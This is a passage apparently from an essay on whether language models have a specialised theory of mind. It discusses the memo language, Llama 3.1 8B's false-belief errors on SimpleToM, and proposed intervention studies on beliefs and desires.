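This view is also compatible with the discovery of general machinery inside language models. Chandra and colleagues describe human adults, and they regard studies of neural networks as complementary to their own. A specialised language can also run on general hardware, as memo does on ordinary graphics processors. Attention heads that detect outdated information could be one part of a network's theory of mind.

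The two accounts predict different mistakes. Memo rejects programs in which an agent acts on something the agent doesn't know, so a language model that reasoned in a similar way should never predict such an action. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly made this kind of prediction in SimpleToM, which is evidence against a memo-like theory in that one small model from 2024. If newer models almost never make this mistake, even in unfamiliar settings, the specialised account would become more plausible.

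Further interventions could also help test the specialised account. If disabling some component impaired answers about beliefs, desires and actions in many settings but didn't impair answers about photographs and Python, that would support the account. Evidence against it would be that every component that mattered for answers about minds mattered as much for answers about outdated records.

A causal model of the mind has to combine beliefs with desires, but so far these intervention studies have mostly concerned beliefs. Researchers could look for activations that distinguish fruit John likes from fruit he dislikes, and test whether changing them also changes which film the model expects Alex to choose. If it does, the model is using the same representation of desire in both cases. To find out whether that representation is specific to minds, researchers would need a counterpart to the photograph,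 which can be out of date like a belief but has no desires. One option is an engine that runs on diesel but not on petrol.
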